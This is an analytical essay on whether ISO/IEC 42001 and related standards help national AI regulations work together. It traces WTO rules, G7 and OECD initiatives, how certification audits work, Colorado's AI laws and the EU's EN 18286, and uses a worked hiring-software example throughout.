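# International standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 as a means of making national AI rules work together

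## How standards gain legal force, and what the G7 and OECD want from them

An international technical standard is a voluntary document that sets requirements or guidance for a product, process or organisation. Experts from many countries agree on its text by consensus in a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The best-known standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is ISO/IEC 42001, which the two bodies published in 2023 and which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. Governments have also been writing their own AI rules. The European Union has its AI Act, South Korea has an AI Basic Act, and Japan has issued guidelines for business. A company that sells one system in all of these places has to deal with each set of rules. The Group of Seven (G7) and the Organisation for Economic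 Co-operation and Development (OECD) have both looked to standards to reduce some of this repetition.

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty on product rules, distinguishes mandatory "technical regulations" from voluntary "standards". Any legal force ISO/IEC 42001 has in a country therefore comes from outside the document, and it can differ between countries even though the text is the same.

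### Who writes AI standards

SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC, writes the international AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894. Countries take part through their national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute or the Korean Agency for Technology and Standards. Under a code of practice annexed to the WTO treaty, a country should whenever possible send a single delegation to each international project, so its companies, academics and officials have to agree on a position at home. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, only that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a point of substance. The near-final draft then goes to a ballot, and it passes if two-thirds of the votes of the participating national bodies are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.

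The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) credits the ISO and IEC documents with matching regulation at a high level while favouring no country or region. But a text that delegates from the United States, China and Germany can all accept will tend to leave open the points on which their laws disagree, and those may be the very points on which a regulator wants an answer.

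In Europe, a separate committee, JTC 21, writes standards for the EU AI Act. It belongs to CEN and CENELEC, which the European Commission asked to do this work in May 2023. Their members are the national standards bodies of European countries, many of which also vote in SC 42. The WTO treaty gives preference to standards from "international" bodies, which are open to the relevant bodies of every WTO member. SC 42 benefits from this preference, but JTC 21 does not because it counts as "regional", meaning open to the bodies of only some members.

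International standards bodies have begun to acknowledge that AI rules cover more than engineering. ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union issued a joint statement at a summit in Seoul on 2 December 2025, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) reports that they promised to include "socio-technical dimensions" in their work and to deepen their understanding of how standards affect human rights. These promises about future drafting matter because a law such as the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and a standard that doesn't address rights can support only part of it.

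### Interoperability, identical laws and mutual recognition

AI rules are interoperable to the extent that work done to meet one jurisdiction's rules also counts under another's, while the rules stay different. Interoperability is easily confused with some more demanding arrangements.

A company that sells the same hiring software in the EU and South Korea would face one set of duties if the two had identical laws, though perhaps two regulators. Under mutual recognition, the laws could differ, but each side would accept the results of checks by the other's assessors. Interoperability requires less than either. The company might reuse its risk assessment and staff training records in both places, but still have to meet each law's additional requirements and go through two separate checks.

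WTO law contains versions of the stronger arrangements, which Locks (2023) compares in *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee*. Members must give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's technical regulations as equivalent if those regulations adequately fulfil the same objectives. They must also accept foreign test and assessment results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives assurance equivalent to their own. For the second duty, the WTO treaty counts accreditation, the official recognition that an assessor is competent, as evidence in the assessor's favour. Under both duties, the importing government judges whether it is satisfied. The treaty only encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements. A shared standard can make such a negotiation easier, since both sides at least know what the assessor checked, but it cannot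 replace the negotiation.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

A standard gains legal force most directly when a law cites it. The law can require everyone to follow the standard, or it can leave the standard optional and treat those who follow it as compliant, which is roughly how the EU's presumption of conformity works. If the standard is optional, a company may still prove compliance some other way, even if doing so costs more and carries more risk. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, a World Trade Institute working paper, concludes that standards are "de facto" legally binding, but this is right only for those a government has made compulsory. Whether a standard is compulsory or optional, according to the ICC, a reference to it can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot extend the law.

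Public purchasing can have much the same effect without legislation. If a ministry buys only from suppliers that meet ISO/IEC 42001, anyone who wants to sell to it must meet the standard. The ICC, a business federation with an obvious interest in the outcome, wants governments to use market-driven standards in their tenders instead of requirements unique to one government. The WTO treaty on technical barriers does not cover government purchasing specifications, which fall under a separate procurement agreement. Private buyers can also require a standard in their contracts, and a supplier that ignores it may then owe damages even if no law mentions the standard. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* notes that WTO members disagree on whether the technical barriers treaty covers private standards at all.

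Standards can also gain legal force through negligence law. A judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may consider what a recognised standard called for. Following the standard helps the defendant but seldom settles the case. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radio receivers, although most of the industry did without them. The court reasoned that an entire trade can lag behind what prudence requires. By the same reasoning, a court could find an AI developer careless despite a valid certificate. Standards of care also differ between legal systems, so a good defence in one country may be weak in another.

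### The WTO rule and its exception

Trade law binds governments rather than companies. If a WTO member needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or soon will, Article 2.4 of the WTO treaty requires the member to use the standard, or the relevant parts of it, "as a basis for" the regulation. The member is exempt if the standard would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of fulfilling its legitimate objectives, for instance because of fundamental climatic or geographical factors or fundamental technological problems.

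The WTO's Appellate Body interpreted those words in *EC – Sardines* (2002), where Peru challenged an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species. A standard is ineffective if it does not accomplish the objective, and inappropriate if it is not specially suited to it. Peru, as the complaining country, had to prove that the international standard was both effective and appropriate. Peru won, but this burden would be hard to meet for a country using Article 2.4 to challenge a national AI law. It would have to show that ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns how an organisation runs itself, achieves the aims of a law about the safety of particular systems.

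Article 2.5 also gives governments a reason to use international standards, because a technical regulation that follows them is rebuttably presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The presumption applies only if the regulation serves an objective that the treaty names, such as national security or the protection of human health or safety. Fundamental rights are not among the named objectives. A government may still pursue them as a legitimate objective, because the list is open-ended, but a rule aimed only at preventing discrimination in hiring would have a weaker claim to the presumption.

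The treaty may not apply to much of what AI companies sell. It covers products but not services, and an AI model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service than a model inside a medical device does. WTO members have not agreed how the existing agreements apply to digital products, according to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*. But Locks records that the EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO committee on technical barriers in 2021, which suggests that the EU considered at least part of the law a technical regulation. Enforcement has also weakened, because the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments.

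The WTO code of practice places a parallel duty on standards bodies, including regional ones such as CEN and CENELEC, to start from international standards. But it gives them an extra ground for departing from a standard, which is that it offers "an insufficient level of protection". A European committee can therefore cite the code to justify departing from an ISO text that it finds too weak for a European law.

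Even where Article 2.4 applies, it affects only the content of a country's rules and does not require any regulator to accept a foreign company's certificate.

### What the G7 asked for, 2023 to 2026

On 30 April 2023, the G7's digital ministers, meeting in Takasaki, Japan, adopted an action plan that backed wide participation in standards bodies "to encourage interoperability across AI governance frameworks" (G7, 2023, Annex 5). They resolved to raise awareness of international AI standards, help stakeholders take part in writing them, and encourage their adoption. They also planned a workshop on risk frameworks, auditing and "potential certification schemes". No government promised to treat compliance with a standard as evidence under its own law.

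Later that year, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, begun under the Japanese presidency, produced the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The tenth of its eleven actions encourages developers of the most advanced systems to contribute to international technical standards and, "where appropriate", to use them, including for watermarking, testing methods and cybersecurity. The code also allows jurisdictions to take "their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions, which leaves open whether a company that follows the code also complies with any jurisdiction's law.

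By the end of 2025 the G7 had almost dropped the subject of standards. Its industry and digital ministers met in Montreal on 9 December, and their declaration treated AI mainly as a source of growth and said a good deal about helping small firms adopt it (G7, 2025). The phrase "standards development" appears once, in a passage on supply chains. The ministers did recognise the value of voluntary reporting under the Hiroshima code.

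In Paris on 29 May 2026, the G7 ministers took another approach to the problem by announcing discussions with the OECD and members of an international network on AI measurement and evaluation. The discussions are aimed at "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". The ministers also welcomed the continued work of a contact group on digital standards, in a sentence that also covered semiconductors and quantum technologies.

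Over three years, the emphasis moved from getting organisations to adopt common standards to making their different frameworks comparable. This is a smaller ambition, because readers can compare two risk assessments and see where they differ even when one cannot replace the other. It may also be more realistic, given how far national rules had moved apart by 2026.

The main instrument for comparison is the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD built after the G7 asked it in 2024 for a way to monitor use of the code. Organisations answer questions organised around the code's eleven actions, including how they assess risk and report incidents. The first version opened in February 2025 and drew 25 reports in its initial round, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, with different questions for model developers, application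 developers and organisations that only deploy AI. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school.

Participation is voluntary, and the answers are the organisation's own account of its practices. The OECD's press release (2026) says that aligning the questions with several risk management systems will promote interoperability. It may help to a limited extent, because a company that has described its testing once can reuse the description. But such a report does not fulfil a legal duty, and a regulator who wants proof will need evidence beyond it.

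### What the OECD compared

The OECD's interest in standards goes back to its 2019 *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the source of the OECD AI Principles. In paragraph 2.5(c), the OECD calls on governments to promote "multi-stakeholder, consensus-driven global technical standards for interoperable and trustworthy AI", where "interoperable" describes the AI. In paragraph 2.3(a), which does not mention standards, it asks governments to cooperate on interoperable *governance*, a point that the 2024 revision was meant to stress. The hope that standards will make national rules work together therefore combines two separate recommendations. Neither is legally binding, although governments that adhere to the Recommendation make a political commitment to do their best to follow it.

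The OECD's evidence that national frameworks could fit together comes from a comparison of how they tell organisations to manage risk. Its yardstick was a sequence of four steps, set out in the OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI*:

- **Define** the scope and context of the system and the criteria for judging its risks.
- **Assess** the risks, including how likely and how severe the harm would be.
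- **Treat** them, by stopping, preventing or mitigating the harm.
- **Govern** the whole process, through monitoring, documentation, consultation and an organisational culture that takes risk seriously.

The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management*, which followed in 2023, compared existing frameworks with these steps. The frameworks included ISO 31000 (the general risk management standard on which ISO/IEC 23894 builds), the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the OECD's own due diligence guidance for business. Some elements differed, but all the frameworks followed "a similar and sometimes functionally equivalent risk management process".

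The finding is plausible but a little less impressive than it sounds, because the OECD had derived the four steps from ISO 31000, the NIST framework and its own due diligence guidance, and so was almost certain to find them there. The steps are also very general, since almost any sensible procedure for handling risk begins by working out what the system is for and ends with monitoring it.

The OECD's later *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* compares frameworks provision by provision. Each due diligence step opens with a crosswalk, a table that matches parts of one framework to parts of others. The table for the first step, building responsible conduct into policies and management systems, covers eighteen frameworks. It includes clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, Articles 9 and 17 of the EU AI Act, Article 34 of Korea's AI Basic Act and the "Govern" function of the NIST framework.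 A compliance team can use the table to find which existing documents to consult when a new law arrives. However, the OECD warns that the table "is not an equivalency framework", because the frameworks' expectations may differ in scope and nature.

The guidance's glossary shows how much frameworks can differ within a single step. Under "assess", the OECD notes that one framework may call for an organisation to examine whether a system is trustworthy, while another covers the organisation's own part in causing a harm, or risks to the company itself. The difference is greater under "treat". The NIST framework allows an organisation to accept a risk or transfer it to someone else. OECD due diligence calls for the company to stop, prevent or mitigate the harm, and to provide for remedy or cooperate in it where the company caused or contributed to the harm.

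Suppose the maker of the hiring software finds that its product ranks older applicants lower, decides that the effect is small, buys insurance against lawsuits and documents all of this. On paper, the company has defined, assessed, treated and governed the risk. An auditor checking whether it followed its own risk process might be satisfied. A regulator enforcing a law against age discrimination would see the same file as evidence that the company knew about the problem and left it in place.

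## What ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 require, and what a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation sets policy, assigns responsibility, manages risk and improves, but it doesn't set a level of performance for AI products. ISO's *Information technology* (2023), the text of the standard, applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services containing AI. Both a company that makes AI hiring software and an employer that only buys it can therefore seek certification, which is an independent body's written confirmation that an organisation meets the standard.

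### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements start at clause 4, after three clauses on scope, references and definitions. Clause 4 requires the organisation to work out its role in relation to each AI system, who has an interest in the system and what those parties require. The organisation must also decide whether climate change is a relevant issue. It then chooses which of the parties' requirements its management system will address, and sets the management system's boundaries.

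Those boundaries can be narrow. If the management system covers only one part of a company, the people who run that part count as "top management". A certificate may cover only one of a firm's ten product teams.

Under clause 5, top management adopts an AI policy, which must include a commitment to meet "applicable requirements", and makes named roles responsible for keeping the management system in line with the standard. Clause 6 covers planning and contains most of what is specific to AI. The remaining clauses resemble those in ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, because ISO uses the same clause numbers and much of the same wording in all three standards. Clause 7 covers staff competence, resources and documents. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out what it planned, clause 9 to monitor the results and audit itself, and clause 10 to correct what went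 wrong.

This design suits a company that works under several laws. It can enter its Korean, Colorado and EU duties in one register, assign someone to each, and check them all in one internal audit. But the company has to fill the register itself, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't list any legal requirements. The standard mentions them, including prohibited uses of AI, only as an example of what an organisation might consider.

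### Risk, impact and the choice of controls

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. Before assessing risks, the organisation must write criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not supply these criteria.

The risk assessment then follows a fixed sequence. The organisation identifies risks that would help or hinder its AI objectives. It estimates their potential consequences for itself, individuals and societies and, where applicable, their likelihood. It compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first. The method must produce consistent and comparable results when repeated.

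A separate AI system impact assessment covers only the effects that developing or using the system might have on individuals, groups and societies. It considers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The organisation can use the findings in its risk assessment, which otherwise starts from company objectives, so that it also includes harms to people such as job applicants.

To treat a risk, the organisation picks controls, meaning measures that change the risk, and compares them with the reference list in Annex A. The Cloud Security Alliance and the compliance vendor Konfirmity both count 38 controls in the list, in nine groups numbered A.2 to A.10. The groups are AI policy, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers.

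None of the 38 controls is compulsory. The organisation must compare the controls it has chosen with the list to check that it has not missed any it needs, and it may add others. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which names the controls it considers necessary and gives reasons for each inclusion or exclusion. It may exclude a control because, for example, its own risk assessment found no need for it. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

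So the organisation chooses the boundaries, the threshold for acceptable risk and, if it gives reasons, the controls. An auditor could object if the threshold ignored a known legal duty, because the organisation's policy must commit it to meeting applicable requirements. But two competitors can still hold the same certificate while tolerating quite different amounts of harm.

### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds

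ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk process but does not explain how to run one. ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, provides that guidance, following the general risk management standard ISO 31000 clause by clause and adding advice on AI where the general advice falls short. According to the OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026), clause 4 covers principles, clause 5 covers building risk management into an organisation's work, and clause 6 covers the risk process, from consulting people to recording the results. Two annexes list common objectives and sources of risk for AI, and a third matches the risk process to the stages of an AI system's life.

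ISO/IEC 23894 contains recommendations rather than requirements, so auditors cannot certify a company against it as they can with ISO/IEC 42001. Notes in ISO/IEC 42001 refer readers to it for advice on how to manage risk and how much risk to retain, but a company can use another method and still be certified. Auditors must know ISO/IEC 23894 under rules discussed below, which may in practice give it more influence than its status as guidance suggests.

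The process fits the OECD's four steps, but it leaves open how serious a harm must be before a company has to act.

### The audit

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Private certification bodies do that, and the organizations they audit pay them. These bodies follow the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets out the same certification cycle for every type of management system.

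In stage 1 the auditors read the client's documents and judge whether the client is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they interview staff and sample records to see whether the organisation does what its documents describe. The client must correct any serious failure before the certification body can issue a certificate. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors make a surveillance visit at least once each calendar year and must carry out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires.

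Accreditation means that a national body, such as UKAS in Britain or COFRAC in France, has assessed the organisation that issues certificates. Companies can also buy certificates from unaccredited organisations, so a careful customer looks at who issued the certificate. Accreditation bodies in many countries accept one another's accreditations for management system certification. This helps a certificate gain acceptance among private buyers in other countries, but it does not oblige regulators to accept it.

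ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds rules for AI. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits under another name. It also may not outsource the certification work.

The standard also requires each auditor to have at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of audit training and recent experience of either ten audit days or three management system audits. A team leader should have learned under someone who has done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits are accepted instead. This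 was probably unavoidable in a new field, but it means that many early certificates rest on the judgement of people who came to AI from information security.

The audit team as a group must understand bias, data quality and risk management, including ISO/IEC 23894 specifically. It must also know the laws that apply to AI and be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed.

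The rules on auditors' access are weaker than those on their expertise, and do not always require auditors to see source code or data. Before the audit, the client reports any confidential material it will not show, which ISO expects may include source code and raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without it. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client grants access.

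### A CV-screening company gets certified

Suppose the company that sells hiring software has two products, one that ranks CVs and one that scores video interviews. Its customers have started to ask for ISO/IEC 42001 in their tenders.

The company writes a scope statement that covers "the design, development and support of the CV-ranking product". The statement leaves out the video product, which is newer and harder to defend. The company lists employers, job applicants and regulators as interested parties and makes a register of the laws in the countries where it sells.

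The company then sets its risk criteria. It decides that the shortlisting rate for applicants over 50 must be at least 80% of the rate for younger ones, a figure borrowed from a rule of thumb that US agencies use for race and sex. In a test, the software shortlists 200 of 1,000 younger applicants and 168 of 1,000 older ones. The ratio is 0.168 / 0.200 = 0.84, so the company records the risk as acceptable and plans to test again in six months. Another company that had set its criterion at 90% would have had to act on the same result.

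The company adopts most of Annex A. It leaves out the control on giving outsiders a way to report adverse impacts because, it says, applicants deal with the employer and never with the software's maker. The reason is debatable, since employers may not know why the software ranked someone low, but the company has written it down.

At stage 1 the auditors find the documents in order. At stage 2 they find that the company released a new version of the ranking model in March without a new impact assessment, which its own procedure required. The company does the assessment, changes its release checklist and gets the certificate.

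| Subject | What the auditors examined | What they did not examine |
|---|---|---|
| Age bias | The 80% criterion, the test report and the manager's approval | Whether the ranking is fair; they ran no CVs through the software |
| Training data | Records of where the CVs came from and who checked their quality | The CVs themselves, which the company withheld as confidential |
| Law | The register of laws and the person responsible for it | Whether the product complies with each law |
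| Use by employers | The instructions that the company gives its customers | What recruiters do with the rankings |
| Video interviews | Nothing beyond the scope statement | The whole product |

A different audit team might have investigated further, for instance by asking to watch the bias test, but it would still have been examining the company's way of working. ISO requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, to guard against one obvious misreading. The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability on which it is based. Customers can ask for that document to see what the company left out.

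The certificate can nevertheless save a company from repeating the same checks in a later product assessment. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a separate certification scheme for AI products to use the management system certificate as an input, although the product would still need its own tests.

### What carries over to other countries

National standards bodies can adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, as Slovenia's did in October 2025. A company can therefore show the same certificate in Ljubljana and Singapore, and a reader in either city can look up the same clauses. The certificate's value in each place depends on the local framework.

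Crosswalks, which match the parts of one framework to those of another, help companies reuse their work. According to The AI Journal's *Global AI Governance*, NIST has published one between its AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. It mainly helps companies moving from NIST to ISO, who can reuse much of the work they organised under NIST's four functions to earn an ISO certificate. The NIST framework has no formal certification scheme, so a company that already has the ISO certificate would get better-organised documentation from adopting it, but not a second certificate.

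Singapore has published crosswalks from AI Verify, its voluntary testing framework, to both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. AI Verify combines questions about process with technical tests of a model, including tests for fairness and robustness. The hiring company could answer many of the process questions from its ISO file, but it would have to run the technical tests because an ISO certificate contains no test results.

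Legislators can go further than a crosswalk by giving ISO/IEC 42001 a role in the law. The best-known attempt is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which required deployers, the businesses that use a high-risk AI system, to run a risk management programme against algorithmic discrimination. The programme had to be "reasonable" given the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, as well as the deployer's size and the sensitivity of its data.

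This gave the standard less weight than summaries of the act tended to suggest. ISO/IEC 42001 was one of several benchmarks, and the provision did not mention certificates. The provision also applied to the employer, so a certificate held by the software's maker would not have settled whether the employer's programme was reasonable. Elsewhere, the act did make different laws work together. If a deployer had completed an impact assessment under another law, Colorado would accept it as long as it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect".

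Colorado has now abandoned this approach. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains. The new act drops the risk management programme and the annual impact assessments, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The reference to ISO/IEC 42001 was removed along with the programme, and Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) names no AI standard.

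The hiring-software company will still have to tell employers there what the software is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, where it is known to fail and how a person should review its output. Employers must explain the software's role to rejected applicants within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. An ISO/IEC 42001 file should contain much of the information that employers need from the company, but the law gives no credit for the certificate. Even full compliance with the new act is no defence if an applicant sues for discrimination.

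Colorado's legislators kept some mutual recognition in a different form. A lender that sends a rejected borrower the notice required by federal credit law need not send a second one, provided the first also meets Colorado's requirements. Businesses can therefore reuse work done under another law without relying on a technical standard. The state attorney general must still adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, and the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) took comments on a draft until 26 October.

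Other states may continue this approach. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 refers to ISO's AI standard and the NIST framework as guidance for businesses that let AI control critical infrastructure. Like Colorado's first act, it requires businesses to consider the guidance when writing a risk policy but does not require certification.

### Do certified organisations behave better?

ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, so the useful evidence comes from older management system standards. The most similar is ISO 14001, on environmental management, which also lets the organisation set its own targets and relies on outside auditors to check the system.

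Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 US industrial facilities in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005). They found that facilities certified to ISO 14001 complied better with air pollution law than others, after adjusting for the chance that law-abiding facilities are more likely to seek certification. They attributed this to the standard's good reputation with outsiders, which gave facilities a reason to do costly work they would not have done alone.

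An average of this kind can hide large differences between certified facilities. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann studied certified facilities in the United States. Some had made ISO 14001 part of their daily work, while others had the certificate but followed the standard only loosely. The facilities that implemented it well had better environmental performance than the others. In an earlier study, Christmann and Glen Taylor found that Chinese firms certified to ISO 9000 implemented the standard more seriously when their customers monitored them and were likely to punish failure, which suggests why firms differ.

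The second finding probably applies to AI better than the first, because the temptation to comply only superficially is not specific to pollution. A software company that wants a certificate only to qualify for tenders has the same temptation as a factory, and it may be harder to catch because its auditors might not see the code or the data.

Potoski and Prakash's result depended on conditions that are mostly missing in AI regulation. American factories had permits with specific limits, and inspectors recorded violations. A management system could therefore help a facility meet a target that someone else had set and would check. Few AI laws contain anything as definite as an emission limit, and regulators have hardly begun to inspect. Where a company chooses its own threshold, as the hiring company did with its 80%, better management may only mean that it meets that threshold more reliably.

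Software also changes faster than a factory. The hiring company might release a dozen versions of its model between two surveillance visits, and the auditors would sample the records of a few. An employer deciding whether to buy the software would learn more from the statement of applicability and the latest bias test than from the certificate alone.

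## Why the EU wrote EN 18286 instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no legal effect under the EU AI Act. Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for complying with the law. High-risk systems are those in uses, such as hiring or law enforcement, for which the Act sets its detailed requirements. ISO and IEC had published ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard, in December 2023, before the Act was final, but the European Commission still asked for a new one. That standard, EN 18286, is the first to gain legal force under the Act.

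### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

EN 18286 is a harmonised standard, a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. It amended the request in 2025, after the AI Act had passed.

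JTC 21 then drafts the text. The European Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered with the committee as observers. They explain the law but don't write the text or vote on it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed all the drafts, so that the committee would learn of serious faults before it finished.

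National standards bodies then have twelve weeks to vote and comment in a public enquiry. Seventeen partner organisations, such as the European Trade Union Confederation, can comment too. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote on the revised text.

After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks whether it fulfils the request and offers the protection the law requires. If so, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

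Citation creates the presumption of conformity in Article 40. Authorities must presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees must prove otherwise. Following the standard remains voluntary. An annex to each harmonised standard shows which legal requirements its clauses cover, and the presumption applies only to those requirements.

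The wording of Article 40 does not clearly cover EN 18286. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the presumption of conformity covers the requirements for high-risk systems themselves, and the European Commission's request refers to Articles 9 to 15. EN 18286 addresses Article 17, which comes later, among the duties of providers. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith wrote that the draft would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. A recital to the 2026 amendments is broader and mentions standards that give a presumption for the Act's "requirements or obligations".

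Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deal poorly with fundamental rights, and if no suitable standard is expected to be cited in the Official Journal soon. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they put more pressure on companies because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

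### How an ISO standard can become European

CEN and CENELEC can use international standards instead of writing their own from scratch. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN and the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC allow the international and European bodies to develop one text together and vote on it in parallel. CEN and CENELEC can also adopt a finished international standard unchanged.

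ISO/IEC 22989, on AI vocabulary, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on risk, are now European standards. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, went through the joint process while JTC 21 was working on EN 18286.

However, adoption by CEN does not make a standard harmonised. CEN has adopted ISO/IEC 23894, but the standard gives no presumption of conformity because the Commission has not cited it. JTC 21 has also drafted a separate text on logging for the Act, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026).

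The Commission says it prefers international standards where they fit the law. It gives ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of one that doesn't, because the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system in the Act. The WTO code of practice allows this choice.

### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000, which ISO/IEC 23894 follows, treats risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, on an organisation's own objectives. The OECD found the same approach in the NIST framework. The AI Act, by contrast, treats risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and it covers harm to interests that EU law protects, including fundamental rights.

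Suppose the hiring company from the previous section finds that its software ranks older applicants lower. It could use ISO 31000 to record the possible lawsuits as a threat and the extra sales from a faster product as an opportunity. Under the Act's definition, the risk is that older people lose a fair chance at a job, and the company's extra sales don't reduce that risk.

ISO/IEC 42001's impact assessment brings it closer to the Act than this contrast suggests, but the company still sets its own threshold. In 2024 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, similarly criticised existing international work for concentrating on organisations and their objectives, whereas the Act needed standards aimed at products and at risks to individuals.

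The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), adopts the Act's approach. Severity depends partly on how many people's rights are at risk, whether the harm can be undone and whether children are affected. The draft also defines "quality" as compliance with the Act, whereas in ISO 9001 the term includes what customers expect.

Smith explains that a harmonised standard, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, cannot let providers choose which controls to apply. Otherwise, a provider could omit an inconvenient safeguard and still claim the presumption of conformity.

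ISO/IEC 23894 can still help a company organise its risk work, but following it does not show that the company meets Article 9, the Act's rule on risk management. JTC 21 is writing EN 18228 so that companies can show this. The draft of EN 18286 takes its definitions of risk, harm and severity from EN 18228, which was still a working draft at the time. JTC 21 therefore had to decide what the quality system should control before it had finished EN 18228, which covers the methods of control.

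### The hiring company's certificate under Article 17

Hiring software is on the Act's high-risk list, so the company will need an Article 17 quality management system to sell it in the EU. The documents it prepared for ISO/IEC 42001 give it a start. An annex to the draft of EN 18286 maps that standard to ISO/IEC 42001, so staff can find the documents they already have.

The table below applies the thirteen points of Article 17(1) to the company's file. Clause numbers come from the October 2025 draft.

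| Article 17(1) | Draft clauses | What the company can reuse | What it must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Compliance strategy | 4.2, 4.4 | Register of laws | A plan for meeting each requirement, assessing conformity and handling changes to the software |
| (b) to (d) Design, development and testing | 8.3, 8.4 | Release checklist and test reports | Tests designed around the Act's requirements, with a set frequency |
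| (e) Technical specifications | 4.4.3 | Very little | A choice of standard or other solution for each requirement |
| (f) Data management | 8.5 | Records of where the CVs came from and their quality | Procedures for every data operation, including labelling and retention |
| (g) Risk management | 8.1 | Impact assessment and test results | A fresh assessment of harm to health, safety and fundamental rights |
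| (h), (i) Monitoring after sale and serious incidents | 9.4, 9.5 | The six-monthly bias test | Data on how the software performs for employers, and a procedure for reporting to authorities |
| (j) Communication | 7.3 | Customer instructions and list of interested parties | Procedures for dealing with regulators |
| (k) to (m) Records, resources and accountability | 4.5, 5.3, 7.1 | Most of the existing documents | Security of supply, and named responsibility for every point above |

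The company could reuse much of the paperwork, but not all of its earlier decisions. It had left the video-interview product out of the scope of its ISO certificate. Software that scores candidates is also high-risk, so the company needs an Article 17 system for that product too.

The incident procedure could also handle age bias differently, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory ranking that once led only to an internal correction might now require a report to the authorities. The company would also have trouble defending its decision to give outsiders no way to report harm, because the draft defines a complaint broadly enough to include one from a rejected applicant.

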